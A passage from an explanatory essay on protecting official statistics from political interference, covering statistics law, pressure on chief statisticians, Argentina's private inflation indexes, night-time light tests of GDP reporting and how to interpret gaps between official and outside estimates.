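| Ministry's data unit | Only if listed | Yes | Only if it is one of the 16 agencies |
| Contractor | Only through the office that hired it | If it acts for the Crown | Only through the agency that hired it |
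| University | No | Only if ministers name it in an order | No |
| Foreign donor | No | No | No |

Even where the law protects official statistics, it may not cover all of them. The EU regulation covers only figures in the EU's statistical programme, so a national office's experimental poverty map of villages might fall outside it. In Britain, the legal duty to follow the code applies only to accredited statistics, and a new modelled figure usually starts without accreditation. In the United States, the Trust Regulation requires departments to support the 16 statistical agencies, but it doesn't give the same independence to the other statistical programmes, of which there are about 100.

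Many of the countries that depend most on modelled estimates are outside all three systems. Neither the deforestation figures that led to Ricardo Galvão's dismissal in Brazil nor the leaked population estimate for Papua New Guinea came from the country's national statistical office.

A drafter could close most of these gaps with a few clauses:

| Gap | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| The producer is not a statistical office | "This Act covers any figure that a public body publishes or adopts as a national measurement, whoever produced it and by whatever method." |
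| A ministry relabels the figure | "Calling a figure experimental, research or management information does not exempt it." |
| The law mentions methods but not models | "'Methods' includes the choice of training data, inputs, model, settings and version." |
| A contractor answers to the ministry | "The chief statistician alone accepts the work, and receives the code, data and every version." |
| A donor and a government agree to wait | "Jointly funded results appear on the date set in the agreement, unless the statisticians describe a fault in writing." |
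| Another law allows political dismissal | "On appointment and dismissal, this Act prevails over any other law." |

If a space agency or data unit produces such a figure, its director also needs protection from dismissal over it. For an agency with many other tasks, it may be enough to give one named official control of the statistics and protect that person.

The first clause could become too broad, because a ministry publishes thousands of numbers, from website visits to parking fines, and no regulator could supervise them all. The law could limit its full protections to figures that determine funding, legislative seats or legal rights, or that ministers present as the national total.

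The law should not require universities or donors to get approval before publishing their own research. That would let the government block outsiders from publishing a poverty rate it dislikes. The clauses need to control only which figures the state adopts and what it may do to them.

### Does legal independence improve the figures?

There is little direct evidence that legal protection works, partly because honest governments are more likely to pass strong statistics laws, and their figures might be better even without those laws.

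Greece is the most encouraging case. In 2010 it made its statistical office an independent authority, and Eurostat, which had repeatedly questioned the Greek deficit figures, stopped doing so that November. But Eurostat had also gained new powers to audit national accounts, and Greece's creditors were watching closely, so the law alone can't explain the improvement. The law also did not stop prosecutors from pursuing Andreas Georgiou.

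British surveys allow a rough comparison of public trust before and after the Act. In 2005, before the Act, 17% of people thought official figures were produced without political interference. In later surveys, about seven in ten of those with an opinion said the statistical office's figures were free of it. Much of the increase may come from changing the question and excluding people with no opinion.

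Britain also shows that an independent office can produce poor figures, so someone still has to check its work. The response rate to its labour force survey fell to about 17% in 2023, and the office had to suspend its usual employment estimates. In 2025, a review by Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant, concluded that most of the problems with its economic statistics came from the office's own performance.

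The US statistical system declined sharply soon after gaining the strongest legal protection in its history. In July 2024, the American Statistical Association found that most agencies had a serious weakness in at least one of three areas: autonomy, support from their department, or money and staff. The new protection, the Trust Regulation, took effect that December. Potok reports that a year later the association warned of a "severe decline" in the agencies' ability to do their basic work, and concludes that laws can help considerably but need committed leaders. The regulation may still have prevented a worse decline, but we can't tell from the timing alone.

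Researchers know more about legal independence at central banks than at statistical offices. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared the legal independence of central banks in up to 72 countries. More legal independence went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of central bank governors predicted inflation better. The same could also be true of statistical offices, but this is uncertain because the pressures on poverty estimates differ from those on interest rates.

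Researchers could test whether legal protection works by comparing how often chief statisticians leave within a year of a change of government with later revisions to official figures. If first estimates are too flattering mainly where chief statisticians leave early, that would be better evidence than a count of countries with good laws. Only 61 countries or areas had an entry for 2022 in the UN's data on compliance with the Fundamental Principles, and 37 of them, including Slovenia, were listed as complying.

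### What elected politicians should decide

Statisticians should not make every decision about official statistics. A census costs a great deal of public money and often obliges people to answer personal questions, so elected representatives should have a say in what it asks. Deciding who counts as poor also requires a value judgment. Two people can disagree about whether a household needs internet access to take part in society without either making a technical mistake. If statisticians made such decisions alone, a government could fairly complain that unelected officials were setting its goals.

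Parliament can decide which subjects to measure, how much to spend and what a poverty line is meant to represent. The statistical office decides how to measure these things and publishes the results, whatever they are. The two kinds of decision differ mainly in timing, because politicians can choose what to measure before anyone knows the result. Their choice should then apply to every region and to future governments.

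A government that expects bad news can drop a question or change a definition. To make this harder, parliament should debate any change in public and apply it only to data not yet collected. Argentina's government did the opposite in 2026 when it delayed a new price index to wait for lower inflation.

Courts can also examine the reasons officials give for a decision. In 2019 the US Supreme Court accepted that the government may ask about citizenship in a census, but it blocked the question for 2020 because it found that the commerce secretary's stated reason, enforcing voting rights, was contrived.

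### What a chief statistician can do under pressure

Much of the pressure arrives as a phone call or a friendly suggestion. The head of the office can respond in steps, starting with those that leave room for a minister to back down:

1. **Write it down.** Record who asked for what and when, then send the minister's office a polite summary: "You asked us to consider the newer building map. Our specification requires the old one until March." Many requests end here, because nobody wants to confirm them.
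2. **Ask for a written order.** Request the legal basis as well, and offer to publish the order with the figure.
3. **Tell others.** Inform the office's board or statistical council, and the regulator if there is one. Store the frozen model and the record of the request where the ministry can't delete them, without releasing confidential data.
4. **Publish on time.** If the law gives the head control of the release, use it. If a minister can legally delay the figure, publish a signed note about the delay instead.
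5. **Correct false claims in public.** State what the figure shows and what it can't show, and leave the minister's motives to others.
6. **Seek outside help.** The International Statistical Institute has issued more than 30 statements on possible breaches of independence. A lawyer should first check which disclosures the law protects.
7. **Refuse or resign.** Decline to sign a figure that the evidence doesn't support, and if the government publishes it anyway, leave with a public explanation.

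Lower-ranking staff can also use the first three steps, but the others are riskier for them. The Commerce Department's revised policy preserves employees' rights under the federal whistleblower law. But Potok lists weaker civil service protections among the recent changes that have harmed American statistical agencies.

When a chief statistician resigns, the public explanation matters more than the resignation. In 2010 Canada's government replaced its compulsory long census form with a voluntary survey. Politicians could legitimately debate whether to compel people to answer, but the minister implied that the statisticians considered the voluntary survey an adequate substitute. Munir Sheikh, the chief statistician, resigned and said publicly that it was not. The response rate later fell from about 94% to 69%, and the next government restored the compulsory form within days of taking office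 in 2015. In Argentina, Marco Lavagna resigned without explaining why, which left the economy minister to present the postponed index in his own terms.

Resigning also has a drawback, because the government chooses the successor. A head who can still publish accurate figures may do more good by staying and making the government fire them openly. Staying becomes harder to defend once the head has to put their name to a number they believe is false.

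## Keep a check outside the government

If a government replaces an honest chief statistician with an obedient one, the staff may no longer be able to stop a false figure, but people outside the government can still publish their own estimate. Even if that estimate is no more accurate than the official one, it limits how far the official figure can move before anyone notices. Suppose an outside group usually finds poverty rates within three points of the official ones. A minister could lower the official rate by one point without attracting attention, but lowering it by eight would create a gap that somebody would have to explain.

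The outsiders need their own data, since an estimate based on the government's survey repeats any false answers in it. They also have to publish their method. Otherwise the government can dismiss their number as a guess, and readers can't tell whether the outsiders changed the method to create a scandal. And they must be able to publish bad news without risking a fine or prosecution, a protection Argentina's private forecasters lacked.

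### Argentina's private price indexes

After the government took over the official price index in 2007, several Argentine consultancies published inflation rates far above the official ones. In 2011 Guillermo Moreno, the trade secretary, began fining them 500,000 pesos each (more than $120,000 at the time) under a law against misleading consumers. He also fined Graciela Bevacqua, who produced her own index after the government removed her from work on the official one. Courts later overturned several of the fines.

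Opposition members of Congress found a way around them. The consultancies gave the lawmakers their estimates in confidence, and the lawmakers, who had parliamentary immunity, published the average every month as the "Congress index". This protected the consultancies but made the number harder to check, because readers couldn't see each firm's estimate or how it was made.

The economist Alberto Cavallo worked in the United States, where Moreno had no authority, and used software to record the prices on supermarket websites every day. In a 2013 study, he found that online prices in Argentina had risen nearly three times as fast as the official index between 2007 and 2011. His online indexes for Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela stayed close to official inflation, so his method probably did not cause the gap in Argentina.

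Cavallo, Guillermo Cruces and Ricardo Perez-Truglia then studied how Argentines used the competing numbers, in *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (2016). They compared households' inflation expectations with the official and unofficial figures, and ran a survey experiment that showed different inflation figures to randomly chosen groups. People appeared to correct for the bias in the official statistics rather than believe or ignore them.

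Suppose, with invented numbers, that the official rate is 10% and people think it is 15 points too low. They expect inflation of 25%, or 27% if the official rate rises to 12%. They can still use the false figure to judge the direction of inflation, but the government gains little from having lowered it. The researchers also found that expectations changed more when reported inflation rose than when it fell.

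People can correct for the bias only if they know roughly how large it is. Argentines could learn this from the private indexes and their own shopping. People can't judge a distant province's poverty rate from their daily lives, so they would probably find a false poverty map harder to correct and would depend more on an outside estimate.

### Night-time light as a test of economic growth

Economic growth is also hard for ordinary people to observe. Economists usually measure it as the change in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, which governments calculate mostly from their own records. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) tested these figures against satellite images and concluded that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%.

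Martinez's data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary of the same title by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. American military weather satellites recorded the brightness of each square of about one kilometre on a scale from 0 to 63. Martinez used each country's average brightness per year, its reported GDP and its political freedom rating from the organisation Freedom House.

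He then estimated the elasticity of GDP to light, which is the percentage by which reported GDP rises when light increases by 1%. In simplified form, the equation is:

**log of reported GDP = country effect + year effect + (a + b × autocracy) × log of light**

The full version also includes the effect of the political regime itself. The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as how late people stay up, so the equation compares each country with its own past. The year effect removes anything that changed for all countries at once, such as the replacement of a satellite.

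If all governments reported honestly and light reflected output equally well everywhere, *b* would be zero. Suppose instead that *a* is 0.20, *b* is 0.07, and "autocracy" runs from 0 for a full democracy to 1 for a dictatorship. A 10% increase in light would then go with reported growth of about 2.0% in the democracy and 2.7% in the dictatorship, which is 35% higher. These values of *a* and *b* are invented, but they produce the exaggeration that Martinez estimated, in which true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. After 20 years at these rates, the dictatorship would claim that its economy had grown by 70% when it had grown by 49%.

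A higher elasticity could arise even if governments report honestly, because oil wells, farms and offices produce very different amounts of light for each dollar they earn, and autocracies may have a different mix of them. Martinez controlled for many such characteristics, including economic structure and development, and the difference between regimes remained.

The difference was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints. For example, a poor country can lose access to the World Bank's cheapest loans if its reported income rises too far, which discourages exaggeration, and the difference was larger among countries that no longer qualified for those loans. It came mainly from investment and government spending, which outsiders find hard to verify. Foreign trade is easier to check because trading partners keep records too. Real differences in how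 countries use light would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

Martinez measured the exaggeration against a baseline of democracies with reliable data, as he explains in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*. If democracies also overstate their growth, autocracies exaggerate theirs by more than 35%.

### Doubts about the light test

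Other economists question how well light measures growth. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024) show in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* that the elasticity between light and GDP changes with the size of the area, the period, the satellite and whether the area is a city. In the United States, light has been falling while GDP grows. They also reanalyzed the data from the 2012 study that introduced economists to night-time light. Light had seemed to explain 77% of the variation in GDP within countries, but the figure fell to 21% once they excluded changes explained by the year effects.

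The satellites now pass at about 1:30 or 3 a.m. and detect only strong lights. They record the street lamps of a new suburb but not the lights of a restaurant that closes at nine, though both add to GDP. In US counties between 2012 and 2019, GDP rose by 0.27% for every 1% increase in lit area, but by only 0.03% for every 1% increase in the brightness of places already lit.

Most of this imprecision affects democracies too, so it would not make autocracies look dishonest. Cities are a more serious problem. Gibson and colleagues found higher elasticities inside metropolitan areas than outside them in China and Indonesia. An autocracy that grew mainly in its cities might therefore report more growth for the same increase in light without exaggerating. Martinez's controls reduce this risk but can't rule it out. His evidence that autocracies exaggerate on average is fairly strong, but the 35%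 estimate is too rough to subtract from a particular country's figures.

Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, gave each country its own elasticity to allow for differences in electrification, latitude and habits. This produced markedly lower estimates of manipulation than an earlier draft of Martinez's study, but it can also hide manipulation. If a dictatorship inflated its growth by 35% every year, the model would assign it a higher elasticity, and the exaggeration would disappear from the results. Martinez's estimates, by contrast, may count honest differences between countries as exaggeration.

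They also found that democracies are not immune. When reported growth was one percent higher than light suggested, the share of people intending to vote for the government later rose by about half a percent. That could mean that exaggeration wins votes, or that the economy really had done better than light can show, for example because restaurants and offices were thriving, and voters were grateful.

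Researchers can now extend these tests beyond 2013. Regan (2025) describes a light series for 1992 to 2023 that corrects for overexposed city centres, light spilling into neighbouring squares and the switch between satellite systems. In several poor countries it predicted local development better than the uncorrected data, especially over time. *Governments manipulate official Statistics* (2024) compared light with GDP in 195 countries from 2013 to 2019 and found more manipulation where government was more decentralised.

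### Why studies of Chinese growth disagree

China is decentralised in this sense because its provinces and cities calculate their own GDP. Their leaders want to report high growth, and the national statistics bureau corrects their figures downwards. According to NBER's *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate*, local GDP figures added up to 5–6% more than the national total between 2003 and 2016.

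Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested these corrections in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, using tax data and other indicators that local governments find harder to manipulate. They found that the bureau's corrections were about right until 2008 but too small afterwards, and that annual growth from 2008 to 2016 was 1.7 percentage points lower than reported. Over eight years, that gap would make the economy about 12% smaller than the official figures showed.

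Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017) reached the opposite conclusion in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*. They started from three indicators that Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly trusted more than official GDP: electricity production, rail freight and bank loans. Analysts usually weight the three equally, but Clark and colleagues chose the weights that best matched changes in night-time light across the provinces from 2004 to 2013. They reasoned that errors in the light data, which come from clouds and ageing satellites, should be unrelated to errors in the economic data, which come from misreporting.

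The new index gave bank loans more than half the weight and rail freight much less than a third. In 2015 freight and electricity fell but loans kept growing, so the index showed growth slightly above the official rate while many investors feared a collapse.

However, this procedure cannot detect a steady exaggeration of growth. Light determined only the relative weights of the three indicators. To convert the index into a growth rate, Clark and colleagues matched it to official GDP growth up to 2012. If official growth had been two percentage points too high throughout, their estimates would have been too high by about the same amount. Their light data also end in 2013, so the result for 2015 depends only on loans, freight and electricity. The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2015, but much weaker evidence about the level of growth, which is what Chen and colleagues measured.

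The argument continues over more recent figures. China announced a growth target of "around 5 percent" for both 2024 and 2025. Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues (2025), of the US Federal Reserve, point out in *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* that this was high for an economy close to deflation and several years into a property slump. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy Rightsizing 2025 Looking Ahead to 2026* (2025) puts growth in 2025 at 2.5–3.0%, against the 5.2% the statistics bureau reported for the first three quarters. The largest difference was in investment, one of the two components that Martinez found were most exaggerated in autocracies.

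Light can't settle the dispute because analysts need GDP figures to convert brightness into money, and using China's own figures may build their exaggeration into the result. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) acknowledges this problem. It applies the national relationship between light and GDP to Chinese cities and finds that official local figures exceeded the predictions by about 2.3 percentage points on average from 2011 to 2019. If national GDP is inflated too, the true gap is larger.

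Analysts can misjudge growth if they borrow the relationship between light and economic output from another country or another scale. In a simulation based on China's gap between city and countryside, Gibson and colleagues got an elasticity more than twice as high for large areas as for small ones. If light increased by 20%, one analyst might use an elasticity of 0.20 and report 4% growth, while another might use 0.45 and report 9%. Tax receipts and the trade records of China's partners are better evidence for deciding between these figures, because they were collected for other purposes. But China's government controls the tax records, so only the partners' data are fully independent of it.

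### How to read a gap between two estimates

Most gaps between official and outside figures have innocent causes, and readers should rule these out before they suspect manipulation.

Definitions often explain much of the gap between official and outside figures. In the year to June 2023, India's official survey put unemployment at 3.2%, while the Centre for Monitoring Indian Economy, a private company that runs its own household survey, reported an average rate more than twice as high. The official survey could count people as employed if they had worked for at least 30 days that year, including unpaid helpers in a family business. The company asked about work around the day of the interview and did not count unpaid helpers as employed.

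The edition of the data matters too. Goes, of Colorado State University, notes that between 2005 and 2020 the World Bank published four different growth rates for Equatorial Guinea in the year 2000, ranging from 1.47% to 18.2%. *How much should we trust developing country GDP?* reports that one revision raised Nigeria's GDP by 89% and another raised Ghana's by 60%. Anyone who compared an outside estimate with either country's old figure would have seen a large gap that the next edition removed.

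Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government announces a poverty rate of 28.0% for 2026 and a university's satellite model gives 35.0%. The gap is seven points, but the two figures are not yet comparable:

| Step | University's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 35.0% | 7.0 points |
| Use the government's poverty line | 32.0% | 4.0 points |
| Move the estimate from 2025 to 2026, since poverty is falling by a point a year | 31.0% | 3.0 points |

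The official figure has a 95% margin of error of 2.0 points and the university's has one of 2.5. If their errors are unrelated, the margin for the gap is:

**√(2.0² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.2 points**

The remaining gap of 3.0 points is within this margin, so it could be due to chance. This one year is not grounds for accusing the government of anything.

A series of gaps can show more. Suppose the two sources have published comparable figures for eight years. In the six years without an election, the gaps were 0.4, −0.6, 0.9, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.7 points, an average of 0.2. In the two election years they were 3.4 and 3.0, an average of 3.2. The difference between the averages is 3.0 points, and its margin is:

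**3.2 × √(1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 2.6 points**

The official figures have therefore been more flattering in election years than chance would normally explain. A constant error in the university's model can't be the reason, because it would affect all eight years equally. But the government might have paid families a cash benefit before each election, which would reduce poverty at once without changing the satellite images. Payment records or a small survey could show whether this happened.

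Another test is whether official figures cluster on one side of a threshold. Suppose districts with a poverty rate of 40% or more qualify for aid, and 22 districts have official rates within two points of that line. If 18 of them are just below it and only four are above, the government saves a lot of money. If each district were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of at least 18 falling below would be about 1 in 460. An outside estimate that puts 11 on each side would strengthen the suspicion that the official rates were manipulated. If the 18 were just above the line instead, local officials who want the aid would have the motive.

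A growth target works in a similar way. If the official growth rate hits the target every year while outside estimates rise and fall, the official rate deserves closer inspection, even if its average matches that of the outside estimates.

### Why an outside estimate can also mislead

Many outside models learn from official surveys, so they share the government's errors. Suppose two poverty estimates are each typically wrong by three points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 because both rely on the same survey. They will typically differ from each other by only:

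**√(3² + 3² − 2 × 0.8 × 3 × 3) ≈ 1.9 points**

If an outside estimate relies on government data, it could closely match the official figure and reassure people even though both are badly wrong. Outsiders should therefore list which of their inputs come from the government. It is better for them to run their own survey, which can be small. With 1,000 households, a poverty rate near 36% and the usual clustering in villages, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Such a survey would be too imprecise to replace the official rate but could reveal a large distortion.

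Outsiders also have their own interests. A firm that sells forecasts gets more attention for contradicting a government than for agreeing with it. Donors want the programmes they paid for to look successful, and they can end their support at any time. International organisations need the goodwill of their members. In 2021 a law firm hired by the World Bank reported that Bank staff, under pressure from senior managers, had altered data in the 2018 edition of the *Doing Business* ranking so that China stayed in 78th place instead of falling to 85th. When the data were altered, the Bank was negotiating a capital increase with its members, including China.

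More estimates can also help a dishonest politician. If five groups each publish a poverty rate, a minister can quote the lowest and tell voters that experts disagree. But suppressing four of the estimates would leave voters with nothing to compare the fifth with. The groups can reduce the confusion by agreeing on a common definition and year for at least one figure they all publish.

### Who may measure a country

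Some governments argue that only the state should publish figures about its people. Tanzania went furthest in 2018, when publishing statistics that discredited official ones became a crime punishable by prison. The World Bank objected, and Tanzania removed the criminal penalties in 2019.

The claim to sovereignty has some merit. Residents bear the consequences if a number reduces their aid or their seats in parliament, and they can vote out a government but not a foreign university. Foreign researchers may miss things that local statisticians know, such as that a village empties during the harvest. A detailed map of where people live can endanger them in a war, whoever publishes it. When foreign groups take the data and hire the best analysts, the national office may never learn to produce the estimates itself.

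These are good reasons to let each country decide which figure it uses for grants and elections, and to restrict maps that could endanger people. They don't justify banning other estimates, because a foreign estimate has no legal force unless the government adopts it. Governments have also accepted limits on this right. IMF members must give the organisation accurate economic data, and it censured Argentina in 2013 for breaching this duty.

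In joint production, the national office and an outside group build one model together, as in Papua New Guinea, so the office keeps control of the official figure and its staff learn the method. But outsiders who need the government's permission to publish can't be an independent check on it. The agreement should therefore let either partner publish a separate version, with reasons, if they disagree.

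Guaranteed access to the confidential survey answers gives outside researchers more freedom. They work in a secure room or on a secure server, as they can in the United States' Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, and staff check their results before release. The staff should be able to remove only details that could identify someone, because the power to reject a result as "misleading" would give the government a veto. The law should set a deadline for answering applications and let researchers appeal a refusal to a body outside the ministry, such as a statistics regulator.

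Access to official data won't reveal that the survey itself was false, so at least one outside group still needs its own measurements. A university in the country can collect them with a foreign partner that holds a copy and has the right to publish. The university contributes local knowledge, and the partner can still publish the figure if the government fines the university or raids its offices. The government could still punish the researchers, so the partners should agree beforehand that the local team can remove its members' names from the publication.

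Once a year, the office and the outside group can publish a table like the one above, showing how much of the gap between their figures comes from definitions, dates and data. They should also report how much of the gap neither can explain, and decide together which places to survey next.
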